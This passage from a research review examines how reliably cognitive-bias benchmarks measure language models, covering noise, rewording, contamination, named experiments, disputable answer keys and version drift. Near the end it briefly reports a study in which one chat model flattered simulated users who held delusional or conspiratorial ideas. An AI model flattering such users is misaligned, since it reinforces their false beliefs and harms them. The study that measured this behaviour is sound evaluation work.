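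After centring, the correlation is 0.74 for the Llama pair and 0.34 for the Llama–Mistral pair, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the Llama pair is really more alike. They come from a standard approximation that converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. With n = 8 biases, the margin is 0.88 on the z scale. Thirty biases, the number in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, would shrink the interval around 0.74 to between 0.52 and 0.87. Even these intervals are somewhat optimistic, because they treat the biases as a random sample from a larger population, and Knipper and colleagues chose theirs deliberately.

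In the last row of the table, the profile of Google's Gemma 3 12B correlates more strongly with Llama 3.1 70B's than Llama 3.3 70B's does, with or without centring. By distance, Llama 3.3 70B is the closer match. Some of Gemma's high correlation is luck, because a search through dozens of models will probably find a good match for any one of them. But correlation is a poor way to identify a model's family if it also finds good matches in other families.

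The similarity between the two Llamas also depends largely on one bias, overattribution, which both resist far better than the average model. Without it, their centred correlation falls from 0.74 to roughly 0.3, while the correlation between Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 12B falls only to about 0.7. A tester who had picked a different eighth bias could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether the Llama fingerprint persisted.

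Even after centring, strong models can look misleadingly similar because no model can score above 1. A strong model can beat the average by at most 0.118 on confirmation bias but by up to 0.474 on framing. Strong models will therefore tend to have centred scores that are slightly above average on confirmation bias and far above it on framing, whoever made them. Subtracting the mean of similarly capable models would help, but that mean would be based on fewer models.

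### The same question asked again

Models usually draw their answers at random, so some of every score is chance. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions twice in each of six sessions over 30 days, so each model answered each question 12 times. In one question, the model must give the probability that a randomly chosen person who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects five people in every 1,000, and the test always detects it but also gives a positive result to 15% of healthy people.

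Among 1,000 people, five are ill and test positive, and about 149 of the 995 healthy people test positive too. The answer is therefore 5/154, or about 3%. People who neglect how rare the disease is tend to answer 85%. Here are two attempts by each model at the identical prompt:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 26% |
| Claude | 10% | 5.2% |
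| Llama | 85% | 5% |
| Gemini | 14% | 10% |
| Mistral | 73% | 60% |

Llama gave the textbook biased answer once and a nearly correct one the next time. A tester who saw only one of these attempts would either make base-rate neglect the main feature of Llama's fingerprint or leave it out, depending on which attempt it was.

GPT-4 gave identical answers half the time across repeated trials on this kind of problem, and every time on some legal questions. These figures are rough because answers of 25% and 26% count as a disagreement, and because the models ran at their default settings over a month in which a developer could have updated them. Alsagheer and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.31 for GPT-4 on base-rate neglect. But they describe this statistic in one place as agreement between repeated answers and in another as stability across different questions, so it is hard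 to know what the 0.31 means.

Random variation would matter less if the wrong answers were the ones psychologists predict. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 classic problems, ten times each. They sorted the answers by whether each was correct and whether it was human-like, counting an incorrect answer as human-like only if it was the error people typically make on that problem.

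Most of the models' errors were not the typical human ones. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 21.7% of its answers, the highest share of any model, but it made other errors in 44.1%. For GPT-4 the figures were 4.2% and 15.0%. Claude 2 had the highest proportion of typical human errors among its wrong answers, at about 37%. Some mistakes were hard to explain as any kind of bias. In a version of the card puzzle, Google's Bard worked out that two letters needed turning over but named only one of them in its answer.

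Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that the same model could answer a problem correctly on one attempt and illogically on another. With only ten attempts per problem, their percentages are imprecise, and the models are from 2023. The largest Llama 2 model gave no answer 41.7% of the time. Still, a benchmark that counts every wrong answer as a bias would give these models high bias scores even though their errors were mostly confusion, and there is little reason to expect confused answers to form the same pattern again.

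Setting the temperature to 0 removes most, but not all, of this variation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating tests even at that setting, because small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change an answer and developers can update a model without notice. Temperature 0 also hides near ties between options.

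The simpler way to reduce this noise is to run each model more times. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave a personality-style questionnaire to each model many times, and the models' average scores correlated at 0.965 or more from one set of runs to another. Averages over many answers can stay nearly the same even when individual answers vary a good deal. For a large benchmark such as Knipper and colleagues', with thousands of responses for each bias, random sampling is probably the smallest problem.

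### The same question in other words

The effect of rewording is harder to average out, because most benchmarks have only a few wordings of each problem. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased questions from standard multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, models chose two or more different answers across the paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions. Models would have changed some of these answers even if given the original wording again, so the figure overstates the effect of rewording.

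*BiAxisBias* (2026) separates the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. It asked eight models whether they agreed with 40 statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question and also repeating an identical prompt. Pairs of answers disagreed 7.00% of the time when the wording differed and 4.17% of the time when the prompt was identical, so about 60% of the apparent effect of wording was randomness.

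The remaining difference may not be real. The researchers compared sets of three different wordings with sets of three identical calls. The share of sets in which the answers varied was 4.25 percentage points higher for the different wordings. The 95% interval for that difference was 0.97 to 7.47 points when they treated all 320 combinations of model and statement as independent. It widened to −0.53 to 8.97, which includes zero, when they accounted for the combinations coming from only eight models.

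The most direct evidence on cognitive biases comes from *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Pagliaro, 2026), which measured eleven biases in eight models with paired control and treatment prompts and expressed each effect as a Bias Strength Index. The paper split the uncertainty in each measurement into a part from random sampling and a part from prompt wording. Wording contributed more for most of the biases. As a result, many sizeable effects were statistically significant when the analysis counted individual trials but failed a stricter test of whether the effect held across wordings.

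Part of that result is arithmetic. The sampling error shrinks with every extra call and the wording error doesn't, so wording will dominate in any study that makes enough calls. The practical lesson is about where to spend them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's anchoring score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.12, and between runs of one wording with a standard deviation of 0.06. The error in the average score is then:

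error = √(0.12² / wordings + 0.06² / total runs)

Running one wording 100 times gives an error of 0.120, while splitting the same 100 runs evenly across five wordings gives an error of 0.054. A tester who used only one wording would also have no way to notice the larger error, because the 100 runs would agree closely with one another.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point with generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that asks how far a score would carry over to other acceptable conditions. The paper is about models that grade language learners' replies, but the same logic applies here. Agreement between runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. The paper's examples also treat a paraphrase that adds a new grading criterion as a different test, so a change in the score would not be a sign of noise. By that standard,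 Knipper and colleagues' five levels of detail are not five wordings of one test, because some of them ask the model to be objective or fair.

Adding more wordings and runs doesn't average out the effects of other choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts temperature and scoring method among these choices and recommends reporting how the result changes under different settings.

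The number of scenarios matters in the same way as the number of wordings. Knipper and colleagues' overattribution score is calculated from 2,500 prompts per model, but these are 125 versions each of just 20 scenarios. If every response were independent, a score of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.009. If all versions of a scenario always produced the same answer, there would in effect be only 20 responses, and the standard error would be about 0.10. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

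That range is wide enough to affect the comparisons above. If each of eight scores has an independent error with standard deviation s, two measurements of the same model will typically be √(2 × 8) × s, or 4s, apart. An error of 0.04 would produce a distance of 0.16, the same as the distance between the two Llamas. Some of the error will have cancelled out in that comparison because both Llamas faced the same scenarios. It would not cancel if a tester compared one model's score on the old scenarios with another's on new ones.

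*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models on survey questions altered in ways known to sway people and, separately, in ways that should make no difference. Ideally, a model would respond only to the first kind of change. The models generally didn't behave this way, and many also shifted their answers after changes that should not have mattered. A shift after a bias cue is therefore weak evidence of bias unless it is larger than the shift that a meaningless edit of similar size would cause.

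### The same options in another order

In multiple-choice tests, a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the order of the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B kept its answer on only 28% of the items in the racism questionnaire, and Qwen2.5 7B did so on only 19% of the items in a sexism questionnaire. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt changed far fewer answers. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

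Order effects can also be mistaken for other biases. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, re-examined common-token bias, a preference for answers made of words frequent in training text. Some effects that earlier researchers had attributed to common words turned out to come from a preference for the first or last option.

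A benchmark can present the answer options in a fixed order or shuffle them. With a fixed order, any preference a model has for a position becomes part of its score and repeats perfectly from one run to the next. This makes the fingerprint more stable but less accurate as a measure of the bias being tested. Shuffling, which Malberg and colleagues did for half their tests, mostly cancels the preference out of the average but adds noise to individual answers.

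### How noise weakens a match

Random error makes two similar vectors look less similar than they are. The size of the effect depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences rather than error. A reliability of 1 means no error at all, and 0 means nothing but error. Psychologists have used the following formula for over a century:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

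Suppose two models have identical fingerprints, so that the true correlation is 1, and a benchmark measures each with a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation will be 1 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6 on average. Someone who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that the fingerprint had changed a good deal between releases. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would average 0.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero with eight biases.

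Measuring only one of the models very well doesn't solve this. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, two identical fingerprints would still correlate at only 0.6. This matters when a tester compares an old model's published scores from a large study with a new model's scores from a quick test.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. If both reliabilities were 0.8, the centred correlation of 0.74 between the two Llamas would imply a true correlation of 0.93. If they were 0.6, it would imply 1.23, which is impossible, so either the reliabilities are higher than 0.6 or the two Llamas happened to match unusually well on these eight biases. The interval of 0.07 to 0.95 is wide enough that a chance match is quite plausible.

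A tester can estimate reliability by splitting each bias's scenarios into two random halves, calculating a centred vector from each half and correlating the two. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the standard Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation between the halves, h, into a reliability of 2h/(1 + h) for the full test. Halves that correlate at 0.43 imply a reliability of about 0.6. The tester can then compare the old model's reliability with the correlation between the old and new models. If both are about 0.6, there is no evidence that anything changed. This reliability estimate doesn't include any variation between training runs of the same recipe, which would add more noise.

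The formula assumes that the errors in the two vectors are unrelated, and benchmarks often break that assumption. All the models answer the same prompts, so an oddly worded scenario can shift several models' scores in the same direction, which raises the correlation. Centring removes a shift that affects all the models equally, but not one that affects only a few related models, such as two finetuned versions of the same pretrained model. Shared quirks of wording can therefore make a temporary fingerprint look permanent, and testing both models on new wordings guards against this. Noise can also make a lasting fingerprint look as though it has changed, which repeating the test on the old model guards against.

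### How reliable bias tests are in people

Psychologists have the same difficulty measuring how biased one person is compared with another. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies with 58,808 participants and found tasks for 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several questions for each bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were.

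Most of those reported internal consistency, which measures how well a person's answers to different questions about the same bias agree. Two also tested people again later. By convention, psychologists regard 0.70 as acceptable, and most of the internal consistencies were higher than that. Berthet and de Gardelle warn that the published figures may be too favourable, since researchers may not publish tests that turn out to be unreliable. The results also varied widely from study to study:

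| Bias | Internal consistency, lowest to highest | Correlation on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Framing | 0.17 to 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.58 |
| Belief bias | −0.15 to 0.82 | none reported |
| Sunk cost | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| Loss aversion | none reported | none reported |

Sunk cost in the table is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. The retest correlations are mostly around 0.5 or 0.6. If a benchmark for models were no more reliable, identical fingerprints would correlate at about 0.6, as in the worked example above. But language models normally start each conversation with no memory of the last, so a tester can ask them thousands of questions without tiring them or giving them practice.

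Different versions of a test agree even less well. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, adapted 13 classic bias tasks into two versions of one survey and gave them to 1,279 people. Surveys with one or a few questions per bias rely on different questions about the same bias being interchangeable. Answers within each version were only weakly consistent, and the two versions suggested quite different patterns of underlying traits.

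A bias can also be very strong on average and still be useless for telling people apart. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* tested 157 people and found an average sunk-cost effect of 2.76 standard deviations. Berthet and de Gardelle nonetheless list sunk cost, along with framing, among the biases with repeatedly low reliability. If nearly everyone shows an effect to about the same degree, the remaining differences between them are mostly error. The same goes for models. A bias that they all show about equally strongly has a large average effect but almost disappears from the centred vectors.

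The reliability figures for humans describe how well a test ranks people on a single bias. A fingerprint depends on how reliably the test recovers the pattern across biases within one model. A benchmark could rank 45 models on anchoring almost perfectly, because large models do much better than tiny ones, and still fail to recover the pattern that distinguishes one large model from another. High reliability across a mixed group of models is therefore a poor guide to how well the fingerprints of two successive flagship models will repeat.

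High reliability also doesn't guarantee that a test measures the intended trait. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, internal consistency ranged from 0.930 to 0.974, higher than almost anything in the human table, but the models' self-descriptions did not match their behaviour well. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) offers an explanation based on 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A model that tends to agree with any statement will answer very consistently as long as agreement always counts towards the same trait. When some statements are reversed, so that agreement counts against the trait, the model's apparent personality changes.

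## When a test measures something other than a bias

A model can consistently give a biased-looking answer for reasons that have little to do with the bias the test is named after. Its training data may have described the experiment, or the answer may be a reasonable inference from the cue. Sometimes the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart by changing the test in specific ways, because each explanation predicts a different result.

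### Experiments the model has read about

A test is contaminated when its items, or descriptions of them and their results, appear in a model's training data. Psychology experiments are an extreme case because textbooks print the problem together with the correct answer and the mistake people usually make. A model will look biased if it repeats the mistake and unbiased if it repeats the correct answer. GPT-3 was probably repeating the correct answer when it solved the card puzzle, since it succeeded only with the cards in their usual order.

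*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 21 models knew four questionnaires on personality, values and similar traits. OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied the key word missing from a questionnaire item 79% of the time, compared with 39% for the average model. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to answer so as to reach a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average. Random answers would miss by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale.

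Some of this requires no memory of the questionnaire, since anyone who understands English can guess that agreeing with a statement about being talkative will raise an extraversion score. The models were also poor at reproducing items from their numbers alone, and their attempts were no more similar to the real items than a plain definition of the trait was (0.31 against 0.32 on a similarity scale). So the study is better evidence that models understand what a questionnaire measures than that they have memorized it. It did not cover bias tests, but a model that can tell which answer counts as extraverted can probably also tell which counts as anchored.

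The experiments that psychologists understand best are also the most likely to appear in a model's training data. *CoBRA* (2025), a system for giving chosen biases to simulated people, uses famous experiments because researchers have replicated them many times. Most benchmark designers rewrite the problems instead.

A small rewrite can show whether a model relies on a famous detail. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) changed the name "Linda" to "Bob" in worked examples that came before the question. With GPT-3.5, this changed the outcome on 182 problems, 164 of them in the direction expected if the model relied on the name. With GPT-4o, 14 outcomes changed in that direction and 18 in the other, which is no sign of reliance, but the split became 64 to 22 when the prompts also called for written reasoning.

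Larger rewrites give the model less to recognise. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a version of the Linda problem about a long-haired woman in a colourful coat reading in a café. GPT-3.5 missed the relevant probability rule and apparently chose its answer because the woman had not confirmed that she was interested in reading. A score based only on the chosen option would not capture this odd reasoning.

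Anchoring seems to persist under this kind of rewriting. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) used altered questions and new pairs of anchors, and examined the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. The anchors mostly shifted these probabilities in the expected direction, though the size of the shift varied a good deal between models. Memorised wording therefore can't fully explain the effect.

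Even when a test's wording is entirely new, a model may recognize the kind of experiment and respond as subjects are expected to. The psychologist Martin Orne described the same problem in people, and called the cues that give an experiment away demand characteristics. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a check that would also work for bias tests. At least two models from other developers read the prompt and forecast the result, once for a person and once for a language model. If the tested model's score matches the forecasts, the effect may be real or the model may be reproducing the literature, since the forecasters would also be right about a real bias that is well documented. The check is most useful when the score differs from the forecasts.

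### The same experiment with and without its name

The most direct test of recognition is to tell the model which experiment it is in and see what changes. Bose (2026) did this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* with PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that first appeared as a preprint in August 2026 and includes 41,904 recorded trials. Some prompts name the experiment, while others present the same task as routine work. Each kind of prompt is used with both the textbook version of the task and an invented version with the same structure.

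Each explanation predicts a different pattern. A model that repeats a published result should show a weaker effect on invented content than on published content. A model that plays the part of an experimental subject should show the effect mainly when the prompt names the experiment. A bias in the ordinary sense should appear on both published and invented content, even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment.

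The results below are for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Conformity is the share of answers that follow a group's wrong answer. Framing is the share of sure choices when options are described as gains minus the share when described as losses. Sunk cost is how much the share of decisions to continue rises when money has already been spent.

| Effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
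|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 | about 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |

The conformity task comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A person has to say which of three lines matches another line, after several actors all give the same wrong answer. In the benchmark, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed them 83.3% of the time on the textbook task and 39.2% on an invented task about matching strings of symbols. In many of these replies, it stated the correct answer and then switched to the group's answer to agree with them.

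The model clearly hadn't misjudged the lines. But this doesn't prove that it recalled Asch's results, because the words "conformity experiment" could work as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests misnaming the task, for example calling the conformity task a study of anchoring, to see whether the model's behaviour follows the name or the task, but this hasn't been done yet.

The framing effect also depended on the name. With the name, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option in the textbook case 99.4% of the time under gains and 37.5% under losses, a difference of 0.619. Without it, the model nearly always chose the sure option under both descriptions. The effect rose to 0.787 on an invented case about failures in a delivery network, so simple recall of the published figures can't explain it. The model may instead have learned that framing experiments generally produce a gap between gains and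 losses. But with only one case of each kind, the increase could be peculiar to those two.

The sunk-cost effect was absent under every condition, with no result more than 0.019 from zero. Models were told in the prompt that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so they could score zero just by acting on that information. Still, Pagliaro's study of eight models also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

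In the fifth experiment, the model divided points between members of two groups formed on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one of two painters. People tend to favour their own group. The model often refused to take part. With the name, refusals rose from 14.4% to 23.8% for the painter groups but fell from 19.4% to 10.0% for groups formed by a coin toss. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.

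Refusals matter because the score covers only the answers that remain. Suppose a model refuses 24% of the time and its other replies show an average favouritism of 0.2. The true average is 0.15 if the model would have split evenly every time it refused, and 0.39 if it would have given everything to its own group. Nobody can tell from the recorded answers which is right, and this uncertainty also affects comparisons between companies whose models refuse at different rates.

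One added sentence could change the results as much as the experiment's name did. When Bose added a sentence describing the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, conformity disappeared and the named framing effect reversed, to −0.319 on the textbook case, but anchoring barely changed. If the model had a single general susceptibility to bias, all three effects should have moved together. But the added sentence overlaps with what the conformity test measures, so the model may just have been following instructions.

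Four of the five experiments ran only on gpt-oss-120B, so their patterns may not hold for other models. The conformity test also covered two of Meta's Llama models, which almost never conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only after a sentence describing it as cooperative and fond of group harmony. It then followed the group in 46.2% of trials on the named textbook task but only 3.8% on the invented one, and this gap is the clearest sign of recall in the study.

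### When the cue is useful information

Anchoring in PsyAgentBench depended on whether the model knew the answer, not on the experiment's name. The anchoring index is the difference between a model's estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 when the anchors have no effect and 1 when the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. For facts that gpt-oss-120B knew, the median index was exactly zero in all six conditions. For invented quantities, such as figures about made-up commodities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01.

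An index near 1 looks like an extreme bias, but it may be the best possible response. Someone who has a rough guess of their own and hears another estimate should combine them:

estimate = (1 − w) × own guess + w × anchor

If a person's own guess and the anchor are both honest estimates with independent errors, the most accurate weight to put on the anchor is w = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ is the typical error of the guess and s₂ is that of the anchor. The anchoring index equals w. When the model has the correct answer, s₁ and w are both zero. When it has no information about the quantity, s₁ is very large and w is close to 1. A rational reader who took the anchor as an honest estimate would therefore produce about the same numbers as gpt-oss-120B. Bose called the pattern mechanical in earlier drafts but now gives the rational explanation equal weight.

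Two changes would separate the explanations. One is to ask about quantities the model has some information about, where an index near 1 would clearly be too high. The other is to tell the model that the anchor is random, which makes s₂ enormous and the best w zero. Tversky and Kahneman showed their human subjects this by spinning a wheel of fortune. Malberg and colleagues also drew their anchors at random, but a question such as whether a manager intends to allocate more than 74% doesn't reveal that. A model could reasonably infer that someone had proposed a figure near 74%.

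Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked recent models 50 factual questions, each with an anchor that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The index here uses logarithms to measure proportional changes. If the true answer is 200, the anchors are 300 and about 133, and estimates of 220 with the high anchor and 190 with the low one give an index of ln(220/190) / ln(300/133), or 0.18.

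Jhang excluded the anchoring results of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from the formal tests because both models could already answer too many of the questions in a trial run. Random anchors had no statistically clear effect on the two remaining models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The average index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039. But Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, had an index of about 0.95 for numbers described as random in the prompt, which is hard to explain as sensible use of information.

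gpt-oss-120b followed anchors on invented quantities but ignored random anchors on real facts. Even together, the two studies don't establish whether it ignored the latter because it knew the facts or because the anchors were random. Testing it on an invented quantity with an explicitly random anchor would distinguish the two explanations.

Jhang also applied this approach to the preference for leaving things as they are. An existing arrangement usually carries information, since someone may have chosen it for a good reason and changing it may take money or effort. When Jhang's prompts said that the current option or the default had been assigned at random and that switching was free, no model showed a confirmed preference for the current option or the default. By contrast, advice from someone who had studied the person's circumstances moved every model's estimates by more than five percentage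 points. Both results are what one would expect if the models distinguish useful cues from useless ones.

A model can also infer more from a cue than the researcher intended. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which other researchers changed only a product's price, from $5 to $8, and asked a model whether a customer would buy it. The model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were higher too, and its estimated chance of a purchase at first rose with the price.

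### Answer keys that can be disputed

Some answers that count as biased are easy to defend. Knipper and colleagues ask which of two men is more likely to be a photographer. Their answer key lists "either" as correct and counts choosing the man with tattoos and a designer shirt as an error. But if 3% of men who dress like him are photographers, and 2% of men who dress like the other man are, then he is more likely to be one. "Either" would be correct only if the two rates were equal. The key makes sense as a rule against stereotyping, but that is a different standard from the laws of probability.

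Tversky and Kahneman's engineers and lawyers problem avoids the difficulty because Bayes' rule determines how much the answers should differ between its two conditions. A photographer question could do something similar by asking for a probability. An answer of 60% for the tattooed man would be reasonable, while 95% would probably mean the model gave too much weight to his clothes.

Choosing a sure gain over a gamble is another disputed error. An even chance of winning $400 or losing $100 is worth $150 on average, so an answer key based on expected value counts choosing a sure $100 instead as biased. But an extra dollar usually matters less to people who have more money, which economists often represent by valuing wealth at its logarithm.

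Suppose the value of an outcome is the logarithm of the person's total savings afterward. For someone with $300, a sure gain of $100 (ln 400 = 5.99) is better than an even chance of gaining $400 or losing $100, which has an average value of (ln 700 + ln 200) / 2 = 5.92. For someone with $10,000, the gamble is slightly better (9.225 against 9.220). A prompt that doesn't mention the person's savings therefore leaves open which answer is right.

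To test for loss aversion rather than ordinary caution, a researcher could keep the final amounts the same and change only whether one of them counts as a loss. In one version, the person has $300 and faces the choice above. In the other, she has $200 and chooses between a sure $200 and an even chance of $500 or nothing. In both versions, the sure option leaves her with $400, and the gamble leaves her with an even chance of $700 or $200. Someone who cares only about final wealth will make the same choice both times. A loss-averse person is more likely to reject the gamble in the first version, where she could lose money.

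Experience and other people's opinions can also be evidence. The biased version of one of Sovrano and colleagues' dilemmas mentions that a shallow way of testing software has always worked well for the developer. A long record of success is some reason to continue, although it may reflect luck or easy projects. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) counts following the majority as biased when a model should evaluate the evidence for itself. But if five colleagues judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time, so someone with no better information has good reason to follow it.

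*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* gives each question three options, which score 1 for the biased answer, 0 for the rational one and 0.5 for one that either kind of reasoning could produce. The third option avoids forcing every answer into one of two categories, but it makes the average harder to interpret. A model averages 0.5 if it always chooses the ambiguous option, or if it chooses the biased option half the time and the rational one otherwise.

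An answer key can also be wrong because it comes from the wrong population. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. To test a model for this bias, Bose asked it to state a preference and estimate how many others shared it, then compared the estimate with how often repeated runs of the same model stated that preference. Those runs agreed with one another far more than people do, so the estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points below the rate among the runs. The model appeared to have the reverse of the human bias, but its estimates might have been quite accurate for people. Bose left this experiment out of the main results.

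Tasks with a computable answer, such as those in *CogBias*, are the least open to these disputes. Researchers who want more realistic tasks can at least state the facts the answer depends on, including where a number came from, how much money the person has and whether switching is free.

### What validity requires

Validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Lin, whose framework for psychological research on language models first circulated in 2025, treats it as a property of an interpretation rather than of a test. A questionnaire that works for people does not automatically work for a model, because changing who answers can change what the answers mean. The framework takes five kinds of evidence from educational and psychological testing. Applied to an anchoring score, they would look something like this:

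| Evidence | What it would mean for an anchoring score |
|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover many kinds of estimate, not just budgets |
| Response processes | The number shifts the answer because of its pull, not because the model recognises the test or takes the number as advice |
| Internal structure | Different anchoring questions give similar results for the same model |
| Relations to other variables | The score predicts anchoring in other tasks and isn't just a measure of factual knowledge |
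| Consequences | People who rely on the score, for example to choose a model, don't make worse decisions as a result |

A test's scores can correlate with those of related tests and still not match a model's behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47 across models, roughly as theory predicts. But neither score matched how the models behaved when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods.

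A score must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough. Lin compares giving a model a personality questionnaire to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it shows its maximum every time but reveals little about the water.

Lin also describes a real case, from a test of whether models understand social blunders. Llama 2 70B did better than both GPT-4 and people, although it was poor at most related tests. It turned out to answer by default that the characters didn't know the awkward fact, which happened to be the right answer throughout the test. When other researchers added stories in which a character did know, Llama's answers didn't change. Repeating the original test would have produced the same high score without revealing this default.

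Pairs of treatment and control prompts solve only part of the problem, because they don't show what the cue represents to the model. Telling a model that everyone agrees with a claim may change its answer, but Lin notes that this need not work the way social pressure does in people, through a wish to belong or a fear of exclusion.

To establish a cognitive bias, a test has to show that its standard applies and that the model systematically departs from it, but not that the model has human motives. Lin favours this kind of definition, which keeps the role of a psychological concept without assuming a human mechanism.

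Comparing fingerprints also requires a test that measures the same thing in each model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers to check this when they compare models or versions. Anchoring questions about facts can easily fail this check, because a difference in scores can come from a difference in knowledge. An older model that doesn't know the facts has to rely on the anchor or guess, while a newer one that knows them can ignore the anchor.

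### Why the cause matters to users

A user who gets a bad answer may not care what caused it. Knipper and colleagues warn that biased outputs could affect people's perceptions and decisions. If a manager mentions an arbitrary figure and the assistant's budget estimate moves towards it, the company may misspend money whether the model has a bias or is treating the figure as advice.

This reply works well for anchoring. Managers often ask about quantities that no model could know, such as next year's costs at a private company, and these resemble PsyAgentBench's invented quantities more than its known facts. But a figure in a real request often comes from someone who knows the business, so following it may improve the estimate. The harm depends on how often such figures mislead, which a benchmark with random anchors can't measure.

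The reply is weaker for effects that appear only when the prompt names the experiment. People asking for advice rarely mention a conformity study, so gpt-oss-120B's 83.3% is weak evidence of what they would encounter. It matters more to researchers who use models as stand-ins for human subjects and describe the study in the prompt. Where the answer key is wrong, the supposed bias may do no harm. For example, recommending the sure $100 to someone with $300 in savings is not bad advice.

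The cause also determines what will fix the problem. Looking up the relevant facts should help a model that follows anchors because it doesn't know the answer, but not one like Qwen3 8B that follows numbers it has been told are random. The two kinds of anchoring would probably also change differently in a new release. A successor that knows more facts could score much lower on anchoring and still follow the first number it sees whenever it doesn't know the answer.

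## Why versions and providers are hard to compare

Checking whether a bias has faded usually means comparing a new model's score with one published a year or two ago. The two test runs may differ in many ways besides the model. For commercial models, the company controls many of these differences and may not announce them.

### Names that point to changing models

Researchers mostly use commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts and collect the answers. Some model names end in a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and refer to a snapshot, a version that should stay fixed. Others, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, are aliases, which the company can point to a different version at any time.

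The behaviour of the model behind an alias can change a great deal in two months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and graded the replies for good behaviour, such as pushing back, and bad behaviour, such as flattery. In mid-August 2025, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times more bad behaviour than good. In early October, on the same 14 conversation openers, it showed far more good than bad. The August run belonged to an earlier project, so small differences in method could explain some of the reversal. But chatgpt-4o-latest scored about the same on both dates, so those differences probably don't explain all of it.

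A model's behavior may change even when its dated name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 that found an average effect of 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the protocol and model name were the same, and concluded that OpenAI must have changed the snapshot without announcing it. A fault in the software that reads the answers could also have produced the zeros, so a change to the model isn't proven.

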